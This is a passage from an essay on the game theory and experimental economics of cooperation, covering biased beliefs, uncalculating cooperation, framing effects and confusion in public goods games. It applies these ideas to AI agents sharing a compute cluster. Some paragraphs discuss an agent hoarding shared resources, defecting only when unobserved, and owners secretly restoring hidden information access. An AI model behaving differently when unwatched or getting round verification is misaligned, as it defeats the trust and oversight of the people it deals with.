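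Schipper's players discover options only by meeting them in play. AI agents can discover them in other ways, and the rest of this paragraph is an inference from his theory, not part of it. An agent might find a missing option by reasoning about the rules or reading a system's documentation, or it might know about the option from its training data. If neither of the agents sharing the two companies' computing cluster has conceived of hoarding hours, they won't discover it through their dealings, and they could go on giving hours back indefinitely. But a new agent trained on accounts of how people exploit shared resources might know about hoarding before it makes its first booking.

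A long record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what a replacement agent will do, because it would look the same whether the old agents had considered hoarding and rejected it or had never thought of it. But finding missing options can also help cooperation. In Schipper's second example, an agent who worked out the principal's move by himself would choose the path that is best for both.

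### When a wrong belief pays

Some mistakes persist because they are profitable. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study players who systematically misjudge what their opponents are doing. A player's bias is a rule that converts the opponent's actual behaviour into what the player believes it to be. Two biases and the behaviour they produce form a *biased-belief equilibrium* if they meet two conditions:

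- Each player does what would be best if its distorted belief were true.
- Neither player could earn more, in actual payoffs, by switching to a different bias or to accurate beliefs, given that the opponent would respond to the change.

The main version of the definition also requires players to get the direction of a change right. If an opponent does more of something, the player may misjudge how much more but must not think the opponent is doing less.

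No false belief about a partner makes cooperation worthwhile in a single prisoner's dilemma, so a bias can help only in games where a player's best action depends on what the other player does.

In one of their examples, two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Each receives the product of the two efforts, minus the burden of its own effort, which is effort² ÷ 1.8. A partner's best reply is then to make 90 per cent of the other's effort. Since each wants to do less than the other, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to do nothing and get 0.

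Now suppose each partner overestimates the other's effort by about 11 per cent. Each chooses 90 per cent of the effort they perceive, which equals the other's actual effort. If both choose 0.9, each believes the other is making the maximum effort of 1 and has no wish to change. Each gets 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36.

If one partner starts to see the other's effort accurately, it will cut its own from 0.9 to 0.81. This gains it less than 0.005, and only until the biased partner matches the cut. The accurate partner then cuts again, and this continues until neither does any work. The correction has lost it the whole 0.36. But a partner that also foresaw the matching would not make the first cut. Adding that possibility to Heller and Winter's example gives four cases:

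| What the partners understand | Effort of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both overestimate each other's effort | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| One sees the other's effort accurately but doesn't foresee the matching | 0 | 0 |
| One sees the other's effort accurately and foresees the matching | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both see each other's effort accurately, and neither matches | 0 | 0 |

Better understanding can therefore destroy cooperation at one step and restore it at the next. In the third case, the accurate partner keeps working because the other partner's bias acts as *enforcement*, a response that makes it unprofitable to stop cooperating.

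The same mechanism can keep prices high. Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, and customers weigh price against distance. With accurate beliefs, each shop charges 1 and earns 0.5. If each believes its rival is charging 3 when the rival is charging 2, both charge 2 and earn 1, doubling their profits at their customers' expense.

A bias that is good for its holder can be bad for the pair. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. A firm that underestimates its rival's output will produce more, and the rival will respond by cutting back, which benefits the first firm. When both firms have this bias, they produce too much. If each makes 0.4 units believing the other makes 0.2, each earns 0.08, compared with 0.11 under accurate beliefs. Heller and Winter therefore predict that cooperation is easier to sustain when players respond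 to each other by moving in the same direction, as with prices, than when they move in opposite directions. They cite experiments by Potters and Suetens that found significantly more cooperation in games of the first kind.

Biased beliefs can also sustain cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma, but the required bias is strange. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 11 while its partner gets 0. Either player can also withdraw, which gives both 0. Suppose each player thinks that a partner who is about to cooperate is going to withdraw. It then expects to get 0 whatever it does, so it may as well cooperate. It still recognises defection and responds in kind, so a partner can't profit by defecting. But such a player mistakes more cooperation for more withdrawal, which is the type of error the main definition rules out.

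These biases benefit a player only if the player is committed to them and others respond to the behaviour they produce. Heller and Winter suggest that people commit themselves by, for example, reading only newspapers that share their politics or following an ideology. Others don't have to notice every change in a player's bias, but most of the results require them to notice with a probability close to one. Similarly, the short-sighted players in Heller's earlier model gained only when partners could recognise their short-sightedness.

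Heller and Winter offer a second interpretation, in which an owner with accurate beliefs chooses a biased agent and the opposing agent can observe the bias. This interpretation suits AI agents well. A company could understand the team game perfectly and still choose an agent that overestimates its partner's effort, because the agent's error earns the company 0.36. The company would then have no reason to replace the agent with a more accurate one.

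Some biases may benefit the people who have them even if nobody else can detect them. According to *Why humans might help strangers*, natural selection may have favoured people who behave as though someone is usually watching, because being seen to refuse help can do them more harm than helping when nobody is there. Suppose a player loses 1 point by helping and 20 by being seen to refuse. Helping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being seen is above 5 per cent. A player who always assumes someone is watching will usually do well, but so will one who estimates the chance correctly and acts on it. An agent that could reliably tell when nobody was watching would do better still by refusing only then. A capable agent therefore has no use for this bias, although it has good reason to keep helping whenever it is unsure if anyone is watching.

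### Cooperating without looking

A player can also know everything about a game except how much it could gain by defecting today, and choose not to find out. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of a colleague asked to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees immediately makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. They explain why with their *envelope game*.

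In each round, the first player receives an envelope that contains the temptation to defect, which is usually low but sometimes high. The player decides whether to open it and then whether to cooperate. The partner sees both decisions and either continues the relationship or ends it. If the partner continues, another round follows with a fixed probability.

For example, suppose the first player gets 1 per round from cooperating and the chance of another round is 0.8, so permanent cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the first player defects, it gets 2 in 90% of rounds and 12 in the other 10%, an average of 3. The partner gains 1 when the first player cooperates and loses 20 when the first player defects.

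If the partner ends the relationship only after a defection, the first player will open every envelope, cooperating when the temptation is 2 and defecting when it is 12. The first player then earns 7.5 on average over the relationship, but the partner loses about 3.9 and would do better to leave.

If the partner also leaves whenever the first player opens an envelope, the first player does better not to look. Once it looks, it loses the partner whatever it does next, so it may as well defect, which earns 3 on average, whereas cooperating without looking earns 5. The first player cooperates even in the rounds when the envelope contains 12, because it doesn't know which rounds those are.

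In general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium when the relationship is worth at least as much as the *average* temptation. If the player looks, the relationship must be worth at least as much as the *highest* temptation for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Not looking is therefore most useful when the relationship's value falls between the two. If the chance of another round were 0.95, the relationship would be worth 20, more than the highest temptation of 12, so the partner could let the first player look.

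Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that the first player will look, the partner does better by paying attention to whether they do, since someone who has looked may defect when the temptation is high. This is their reply to the objection that looking doesn't harm the partner, so the partner has no reason to punish it.

They also simulated two populations in which more successful strategies spread. For each of 50 values of the payoff from cooperation, they started from random mixtures of strategies and ran 1,000 generations. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, so the behaviour can spread without anyone working out its advantages. Others settled on defection, which is an equilibrium at every value of the payoff.

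*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to a single encounter. Suppose a player gets 2 points for cooperating, while defecting gives 1 point nine times out of ten and 6 points the tenth time, for an average of 1.5. A player who hasn't looked at the payoffs knows only the average, and will cooperate. A player who has looked will defect one time in ten. If defection would hurt the partner badly enough, the partner will deal only with someone who hasn't looked. This works because cooperating is better on average. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives the player more, so it would defect whether it looked or not.

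### Do people trust those who don't look?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this idea in two experiments with economic games. In the first, participants chose whether to reveal the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the second, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. These uncalculating cooperators were seen as more trustworthy than people who cooperated after calculating, and were in fact more trustworthy.

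The difference between observed and unobserved decisions matters because an audience should have no effect if people skipped the calculation only to save effort. But the finding may not be reliable. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one replication attempt, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. Hoffman and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which participants read about people who returned lost wallets and thought better of those who did so without hesitating. That supports the claim that observers care about calculation, but not the claim that people avoid calculating in order to impress them.

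The failed replication doesn't affect the mathematics of the envelope game, but it leaves us less certain that human cooperation works as the game describes, and therefore that a more calculating agent would lose people's trust.

### Could a capable agent choose not to look?

The envelope game assumes that players can't look secretly, which is plausible for people. Hoffman and colleagues point out that deliberating slows a person's reactions, widens the pupils and raises the heart rate, and that people often have to ask questions to find out what a favour will require of them. Where people look is also revealing. In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff (2025) found that players' choices in single prisoner's dilemmas were related to their eye movements and to which outcomes they attended to.

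None of these signs would help someone dealing with an AI agent. Software can check a payoff in a fraction of a second, and can answer quickly or slowly whether or not it has checked. An agent's statement that it hasn't looked is no better evidence, because an agent that had looked could say the same.

Other parties can control and record the information that reaches a software agent, which they can't do with a person's thoughts. Suppose spare hours on the shared cluster usually resell for very little but fetch a high price one day in ten. One company could run its booking agent without access to resale prices and have the cluster's operator log the agent's queries. If the other company trusted the operator, it could use the log to check that the agent hadn't looked at the prices.

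A log that shows no price queries would not be enough, though. The other company would also have to know that the agent couldn't infer the price or get it from another tool or another agent working for the same owner. A sudden rush of bookings might reveal that prices are high, and a more capable agent would need fewer clues. The checks would have to continue for as long as the relationship did, because the owner would always be tempted to restore access in secret. With the numbers used for the envelope game, a player who could look undetected would earn 7.5 instead of 5.

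The company could instead commit its agent to giving hours back at any price. If the other side could verify this commitment, it wouldn't matter what the agent knew. But the other side would have to inspect the agent's program or predict its behaviour reliably. If it can do neither, the companies could make their relationship worth more than the highest price an hour is likely to fetch.

An agent that knows prices vary can choose not to learn today's price, but it can't choose to be unaware of hoarding, because it would have to think of hoarding to make that choice. A capable agent could therefore keep the ignorance that the envelope game rewards, if others could verify it, but it could not deliberately return to the unawareness in Schipper's examples.

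## Human experiments on labels, framing and misread payoffs

People in a laboratory game almost certainly know they can defect, because the instructions list it as an option. But they can still misread what it pays, and experimenters have tried to measure how much human cooperation comes from such mistakes. One way to start is to keep a game's payoffs fixed and change only its description.

### One dilemma with two names

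In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same for everyone, but the experimenters told some students it was the Wall Street Game and others it was the Community Game. In the first round, about a third cooperated under the Wall Street name and about two thirds under the Community name. The name also affected cooperation over the whole game. Most Wall Street players ended with fewer points, according to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), written for law classes.

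A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, also found a large effect. In both experiments, people who knew the players predicted their choices. These predictors expected the game's name to matter far less than it did, and the players they considered cooperative cooperated no more than the rest.

A name might change what players want, for example by making them ashamed to exploit a partner. It might change what they expect the partner to do. Or it might change what they think the game is, so that they misjudge what each action earns.

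Since defecting in a single encounter earns more whatever the partner does, a change in expectations matters only to players who already want to treat a partner as the partner treats them. Take the payoffs used earlier, and suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner feels as bad to a player as losing 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 1 to this player instead of 3, and cooperating is still worth 2. If the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is the better choice when

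2*p* − (1 − *p*) > *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/2.

If a name raises *p* from 40 to 60 per cent, this player switches from defecting to cooperating, although the player's wishes and understanding of the game haven't changed. Names do seem to affect expectations. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Liberman and colleagues' labels also influenced whether players thought the other player would cooperate.

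Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested whether a game's name changes what players want or what they expect each other to do. They described a prisoner's dilemma in neutral terms except for its name, which was either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. The Community name produced more cooperation when both players chose at the same time. The name made no difference when one player chose after seeing the other's move, or when only one of the two players controlled her own action.

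A player who has already seen the partner's move doesn't need to guess it. So if the word "Community" made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in all three versions. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) explains this reasoning for the change from simultaneous to sequential play. The first mover still has to guess how the other player will respond, but if second movers respond the same way under both names, first movers have no reason to expect the name to matter. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that their results fit an effect on expectations, not a new desire to cooperate.

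Two other experiments also suggest that framing has no fixed effect, even in direction. *Do people care about context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) found no effect of framing in dictator games, in which one person decides how to share money and the other has no say. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game in which some players moved before others, and found that people contributed significantly more under the Wall Street name. This difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them.

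Misreading the payoffs is the only one of the possible explanations that is strategic blindness. A player who cooperates because the name makes defection look unprofitable would stop after reading the payoff table correctly. The other explanations don't involve a mistake. A player may want different things under a different name, or may expect more cooperation in the Community Game, where people did cooperate more. If a player with that expectation wants to match a cooperative partner, cooperating is the best response even for someone who fully understands the game. A capable agent with the same wish would also have good reason to treat the name as evidence of what its partner will do.

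### The public goods game

Most attempts to measure misreading use the *public goods game*, a prisoner's dilemma for several players. In the version in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995), five players each receive 60 tokens. A player earns one cent for each token they keep. Each token they put into a common fund earns half a cent for every player, including the contributor. A contributed token therefore earns the group 2.5 cents in total, but the contributor earns half a cent less than they would by keeping it.

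If each player contributes either everything or nothing, they earn the following amounts in cents:

| Number who contribute everything | Each contributor earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 |
| 5 | 150 | – |

If all five players contribute their 60 tokens, each earns 150 cents, compared with 60 if none does. But whatever the other four do, a player earns 30 cents more by keeping all 60 tokens than by contributing them. Economists call a player who keeps them all a *free rider*.

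Andreoni reports that people in typical experiments of this kind begin by contributing about half their tokens and contribute only 15 to 25 per cent by the tenth round. A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, so the only possible mistake is to contribute too much, and any confusion looks like cooperation. In experiments where the selfish choice is to contribute some tokens but not all, people can err in both directions, and their average behaviour is much closer to what the theory predicts.

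People often contribute more when others do, which makes them *conditional cooperators*. A fair-minded player may do this knowing that it loses money. A selfish player may do it after mistaking the game for something like a stag hunt, in which joining in pays if enough others do too. The two look the same while they play with other people, but they should behave differently once their contributions can't help anyone, or once the selfish player discovers the mistake.

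The description of the game affects how many people make such mistakes. In *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström compared a version in which players give to the fund with one in which they take from it. They found that the framing changed people's misperceptions of the incentives, and that these changes were linked to the framing's effect on cooperation. In another experiment, Ferraro and Vossler had people play with computers. The people contributed less when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". A computer gains nothing from either, so kindness and expectations about other people can't easily explain the difference. The word "investment" may suggest that the money will come back with a profit.

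### Removing the reasons to be kind

Andreoni wanted to know how much people would contribute if they had no reason to be kind. He assigned 120 economics students to three conditions of 40 each and put them into new groups of five in each of ten rounds, so that nobody could build a reputation.

In one condition, Andreoni had players play the ordinary game. In another, he paid them according to their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the player who had earned most in the game to 65 cents for the player who had earned least. Keeping every token was still the best choice, but the five cash payments always added up to the same amount, so contributing could no longer make the group richer. Andreoni attributed the remaining contributions to confusion. In the last condition, players learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings, so he could separate the effect of being paid by rank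 from the effect of knowing one's rank.

On average, 72 per cent of players contributed something in an ordinary round, 57 per cent when they also knew their rank, and 25.5 per cent when he paid them by rank. He therefore divided the decisions to contribute in the ordinary game as follows:

- 33 per cent came from confusion, because people contributed even when they were paid by rank.
- 43 per cent came from kindness, because these contributions disappeared when ordinary earnings gave way to payment by rank.
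- 23 per cent could have come from either, because information about rank was enough to stop them.

Confusion thus accounted for 33 to 57 per cent of decisions to contribute. The share fell with experience, from 81 per cent in round one to 14 per cent in round ten. A questionnaire after the last round supports the lower figure. Of the 22 people who still contributed in the ordinary game's final round, only two failed to work out which choice would earn them most.

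The method exaggerates confusion. Paying players by rank makes the game more complicated, and some people may contribute out of kindness even when this can't raise the group's earnings. One player switched to contributing all his tokens halfway through the ranked game to "give others a chance", and the calculation counts him as confused.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban had 20 students play in groups of four and another 32 each play with three computers. They told the 32 that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and showed them their total before each decision. Nobody else could benefit from what these students contributed, yet they contributed 28.6 per cent of their tokens, compared with 52.8 per cent for students playing with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounted for 54 per cent of contributions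 in the ordinary game.

This calculation assumes that people are equally confused in both settings. They might be less confused with computers, because the incentives are easier to see, which would make 54 per cent too low. The figure would be too high if some students wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy. The calculation also does not separate the other reasons for contributing. The human groups stayed the same for ten rounds, so some players who were neither kind nor confused may have contributed to keep the others contributing, as rational players do when they imitate tit-for-tat in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

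### Matching a machine that plays at random

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West asked whether conditional cooperators care about fairness. Each participant had 20 units and played in a group of four. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6. Participants first played with three computers that contributed random amounts, and stated how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the computers.

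ZME Science quotes the paper as finding that 21 per cent of the 72 participants never contributed and 50 per cent contributed more when the computers did. Earlier experiments had found about the same mix when people played with other people. The participants then played with one another, and their behaviour was correlated with how they had played with the computers. Those who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more.

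Unlike the earlier experiments, the study doesn't separate contributions made out of confusion from those made out of kindness. But if people behave the same way whether or not anyone can benefit, a concern with fairness explains very little of their behaviour. Burton-Chellew said in *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), a press release from Oxford University, that many conditional cooperators appeared "to think that being generous towards others will make them money".

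In a larger experiment, reported in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people stated how much they would contribute with human partners and with computer partners. They contributed an average of 34 per cent of their units with people and 30 per cent with computers. Only 7 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would. Another 9 per cent gave nothing to either, and 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. Laziness doesn't explain the contributions to computers, because 70 per cent of participants still made them when the form already had a zero in every box and they had to change the entries to contribute.

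Some participants may have treated the computer as if it were a person. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as much with a computer as with a human, but defected 16 per cent more often against a roulette wheel. They weren't told how the computer worked, whereas participants in the 2022 experiment knew that the computers would choose at random and had to click a button confirming that they were in a group with the computer only. One possible explanation in that study's discussion is that cooperation is so habitual that people carry it into situations where it helps nobody, in which case it would reflect neither a misread payoff nor a considered wish to be fair.

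The estimates of confusion look very far apart until we compare players with the same amount of experience. The table shows contributions where kindness had little or no purpose, as a share of contributions in the ordinary game:

| Study | How it removed reasons for kindness | First or only decision | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Payment by rank | 58% | 20% |
| Houser and Kurzban | Computer partners | 74% | 27% |
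| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* | Computer partners | 89% | – |

These are shares of the tokens contributed, not of the decisions to contribute, so Andreoni's figures differ from those given earlier. Confusion could account for more than half of initial contributions in all three experiments, but for only about a quarter or less of contributions by the end of the two that lasted ten rounds.

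### Why contributions fall

If people contribute by mistake, contributions should fall as they learn. Houser and Kurzban explain the whole decline in their ordinary game this way. Over ten rounds, contributions to computers fell from 46 to 14 per cent of tokens, while contributions in human groups fell only from 62 to 51 per cent. The difference between the two, which estimates cooperation for other reasons, rose from 16 to 37 per cent of tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were giving up on each other.

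Andreoni explains the decline differently from Houser and Kurzban. In his data, confusion fell mostly in the first five rounds, but about as many people went on contributing because more of them did so out of kindness. The later drop came mainly from kind players who stopped contributing, perhaps because others had not returned their kindness. Andreoni changed the groups every round, while Houser and Kurzban kept them fixed, which may explain part of the difference.

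To separate learning from disappointment, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* varied whether players saw their own earnings and the rest of their group's contributions after each round. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see what others had contributed, which supports learning as the main cause of the decline. However, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version that gave players very limited information, and concluded that simple learning could not produce the pattern usual in the standard game.

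### Teaching people the game first

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), repeated the 2016 experiment with modifications, including a quiz that participants had to answer correctly before playing. Afterwards, only 2.5 per cent of participants in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other misunderstood the game by the researchers' measure. Participants contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed significantly. The researchers concluded that people contribute to other people mainly out of concern for them, and suggested that social norms might explain the contributions to computers.

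Critics objected to how the study measured understanding. It asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most in a one-shot game if the others had contributed 30 units in total, whereas the 2016 study had asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74 per cent of participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got the older question wrong, even after passing the quiz. Someone who understands the game should get both questions right. But a player may know that zero is best against a fixed total of 30 and still believe that contributing can persuade others to contribute in the same round. The paper also cites an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40 per cent failed a question similar to the new one.

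Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the study could not show that training had removed the confusion found in earlier work, because it had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training. They also thought that substantial contributions to computers were hard to reconcile with the claim that hardly anyone was confused. Wang and colleagues answered both criticisms, and argue in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

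Both sides could be partly right. The gap in how people treat human and computer partners after training is good evidence that people who have been taught the game still care about one another. It doesn't show that people in earlier experiments, who had less training, understood the game as well.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* comes closest to testing what happens when people's confusion about the best strategy is corrected. Some participants were told explicitly which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This made no statistically significant difference to what they contributed or what they expected of others. If such confusion were behind most contributions, telling people the best strategy should have reduced them.

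But people don't always absorb what they read. *Is intuition really cooperative?*, a study mainly about whether quick decisions are more cooperative, measured how many online participants understood both which choice earned the most for themselves and which earned the most for the group. After short instructions, 43 per cent did. Longer instructions with numerical examples reduced the figure to 32 per cent, and adding a tool to the instructions raised it to only 51 per cent. So when information doesn't change behaviour, that is evidence against confusion only to the extent that participants took the information in.

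### Cooperation without the confusion

An AI agent that understood the public goods game would not contribute because it mistakenly expected to profit. That mistake seems to explain a large part of people's first contributions, but a much smaller part of what they still contribute after ten rounds. Other contributions could continue, because a player who understands the game may still want to help, match what others do, or keep the same partners contributing later.

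People bring such wishes to the laboratory, whereas an AI agent has them only if its training or instructions produce them. An agent that aimed only to earn income for its client would contribute nothing in a single round, like the 9 per cent of people who gave nothing to humans or computers. An agent that understood the game and cared about fairness would behave like the 7 per cent who cooperated conditionally with people but not with computers. Partners that play at random are therefore a useful test, because an agent that aims only for income and still contributes to them has misread the game.

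Subtracting the confused share can also misestimate how much cooperation would remain, because people respond to one another. Suppose four players have 20 units each. Two contribute everything because they wrongly think it earns them more. The other two understand the game but like to match the average that the rest of the group gave in the previous round. All four contribute 20. If the two confused players discover their mistake and stop contributing, subtracting their share leaves half the contributions. But the other two each see that the rest of the group gave an average of 6.7, so they contribute 6.7 in the next round, then 2.2, then 0.7. Contributions almost disappear within three rounds, although these two players' preferences haven't changed.

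With four such matchers in the group and no confused players, contributions depend on what the players expect at the start. If each expects the others to contribute 20, all will contribute 20 in every round. If each expects them to contribute nothing, none will ever contribute. A name like the Community Game could therefore still affect contributions among players who understand the game perfectly.

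## Human experiments on experience, foresight and intelligence

People lose much of their confusion about what a contribution earns within ten rounds of a public goods game, but they take far longer to learn to reason back from the last round of a repeated dilemma. If they cooperate because they haven't learned to reason this way, they should cooperate less as they gain experience, and good reasoners should cooperate less than poor ones.

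### Four hundred games in twenty days

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same people play the game online on twenty consecutive weekdays. Each day, they played twenty games of ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner for each game. In each round, players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, playing an average of 375 games each.

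On the first day, players cooperated in more than 80 per cent of opening rounds. Over the next few days they began to defect earlier in each game, as backward induction predicts. After about day seven, the round in which they first defected stopped changing measurably from day to day. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout.

The average combines two groups of players. At first, 58 of the 94 players cooperated as long as their partners did, but then they started defecting in round ten, and later in round nine, eight or seven. The other 36, whom Mao and colleagues call *resilient cooperators*, almost never defected first, even in the last round. In a final survey, 33 of the 36 said they had deliberately refused to defect first, even after seeing others behave selfishly. Some said they cared about the other person or about fairness, while others thought that cooperating would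 pay in the long run. The resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the other players on every day after the first.

The resilient cooperators also gave everyone else a reason to wait. Suppose that 40 per cent of partners never defect first, and that all the others first defect in the same round. A player can defect one round before they do, or cooperate until round ten unless the partner defects sooner. The payoffs imply these average scores for a whole game:

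| Round in which the other 60% first defect | Defect one round earlier | Cooperate until round ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 49.6 |
| 9 | 48 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 46 | 46 |
| 7 | 44 | 44.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 42.4 |

Defecting early protects the player against the 60 per cent but gives up several rounds of cooperation with the 40 per cent. If the others first defect in round eight, defecting early earns the same as waiting, and if they defect any earlier, waiting earns more. From the second week of the experiment, the players who weren't resilient cooperators first defected in round 8.2 on average.

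Mao and colleagues reached a similar result by simulating players who learn from their past opponents' moves. Without resilient cooperators, defection spread back to round one within 400 games. When resilient cooperators made up 40 per cent of the population, defection spread back only to near the end of the game, and it had gone no further after 4,000 games. Cooperation unravelled completely only when they made up less than about 10 per cent. With these payoffs, the earlier calculation for a small doubt about a rival gives a threshold of exactly 10 per cent.

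The simulation assumes that resilient cooperators never give up, but some participants who looked like resilient cooperators did give up. One wrote that after a while "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again" and described defecting first in round ten, then in round nine, then in round eight. Participants could also have guessed that they would meet the same people again over the month, which may have made them more cooperative than strangers would be.

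### What speeds up unravelling

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five of them, with 340 participants, and found two kinds of learning with opposite effects on cooperation. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a *threshold strategy*, in which they cooperate until a chosen round as long as their partner does, then defect for the rest of the game. As the haphazard early defections disappear, cooperation in the first rounds rises. Meanwhile, players move their thresholds to earlier rounds, so cooperation in the last rounds falls. An experiment that stops after a few games can therefore make it look as if people are learning to cooperate.

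Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In both the easy and hard versions, two cooperators earned 51 each and two defectors earned 39 each. A lone defector earned 63 in the easy version and 87 in the hard one, while its partner earned 22 and 5 respectively. Following grim trigger is better than defecting throughout only if a player thinks the partner is likely enough to follow it too. The third column below shows the minimum probability required.

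| Version | Rounds | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Hard | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The two middle rows test the idea that people cooperate because they can't reason back far enough. Backward induction takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game as in the four-round game, but a player needs the same confidence in the partner in both. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games. People seem to cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain, and the number of steps seems to matter little.

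Cooperation still unravelled. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which it most often broke down came one round earlier for every ten games played. To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated a thousand games. First-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could stay above 80 per cent, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions it soon dropped below 10 per cent. When they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the hard game's payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. Players who learn in the same way can therefore lose cooperation quickly or hardly at all, depending on the payoffs.

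Embrey and colleagues also removed the most cooperative players from their simulations and found that this sped up unravelling only a little. Mao and colleagues think such players stop unravelling. Their evidence is better, because they watched people for hundreds of games, while Embrey and colleagues extrapolated from 30 at most. In one session it is hard to tell a player who will never defect first from one who just hasn't done so yet. But Mao and colleagues used payoffs that favour cooperation, and nobody has shown that resilient cooperators would be as common or as resilient in a game like the hard one.

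### Chess players and the centipede

Chess players spend years working out what will happen several moves ahead, so economists have used them to test whether skill at backward induction destroys cooperation. The usual test is a longer version of the centipede game that Ann and Bob played in Aumann's proof. White and Black take turns either to stop the game or to pass. The table shows the payoffs in dollars if the player whose turn it is stops:

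| | 1: White | 2: Black | 3: White | 4: Black | 5: White | 6: Black | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White gets** | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 32 | 256 |
| **Black gets** | 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 128 | 64 |

As in the shorter game, backward induction leads a selfish White to stop at the first move, taking $4.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, including every grandmaster. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page that tabulates their data, reports that 26 of 26 grandmasters, 22 of 29 international masters and 7.5 per cent of students stopped there.

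In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment at two American chess tournaments and found almost the opposite. White stopped at the first move in only 3.9 per cent of 102 games, and none of the 16 grandmasters who played White did so.

They also had the same people play *race to 100*, a game that tests backward reasoning without involving kindness or trust. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent can then reach only 91 to 99. To be sure of reaching 90, the player must first reach 80, and so on back to 10. The second player can therefore always win by bringing the total to each multiple of 10.

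In 57 per cent of games, one player reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. When the players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and the winner played perfectly from the start in only 13 per cent of games. So even expert backward reasoning transfers poorly to a slightly unfamiliar problem.

Fifteen people played both versions of race to 100 perfectly. In the centipede game, ten of them could have stopped at the first move, and none did. Across all their moves, they stopped only 17 per cent of the time, about as rarely as the worst players of race to 100.

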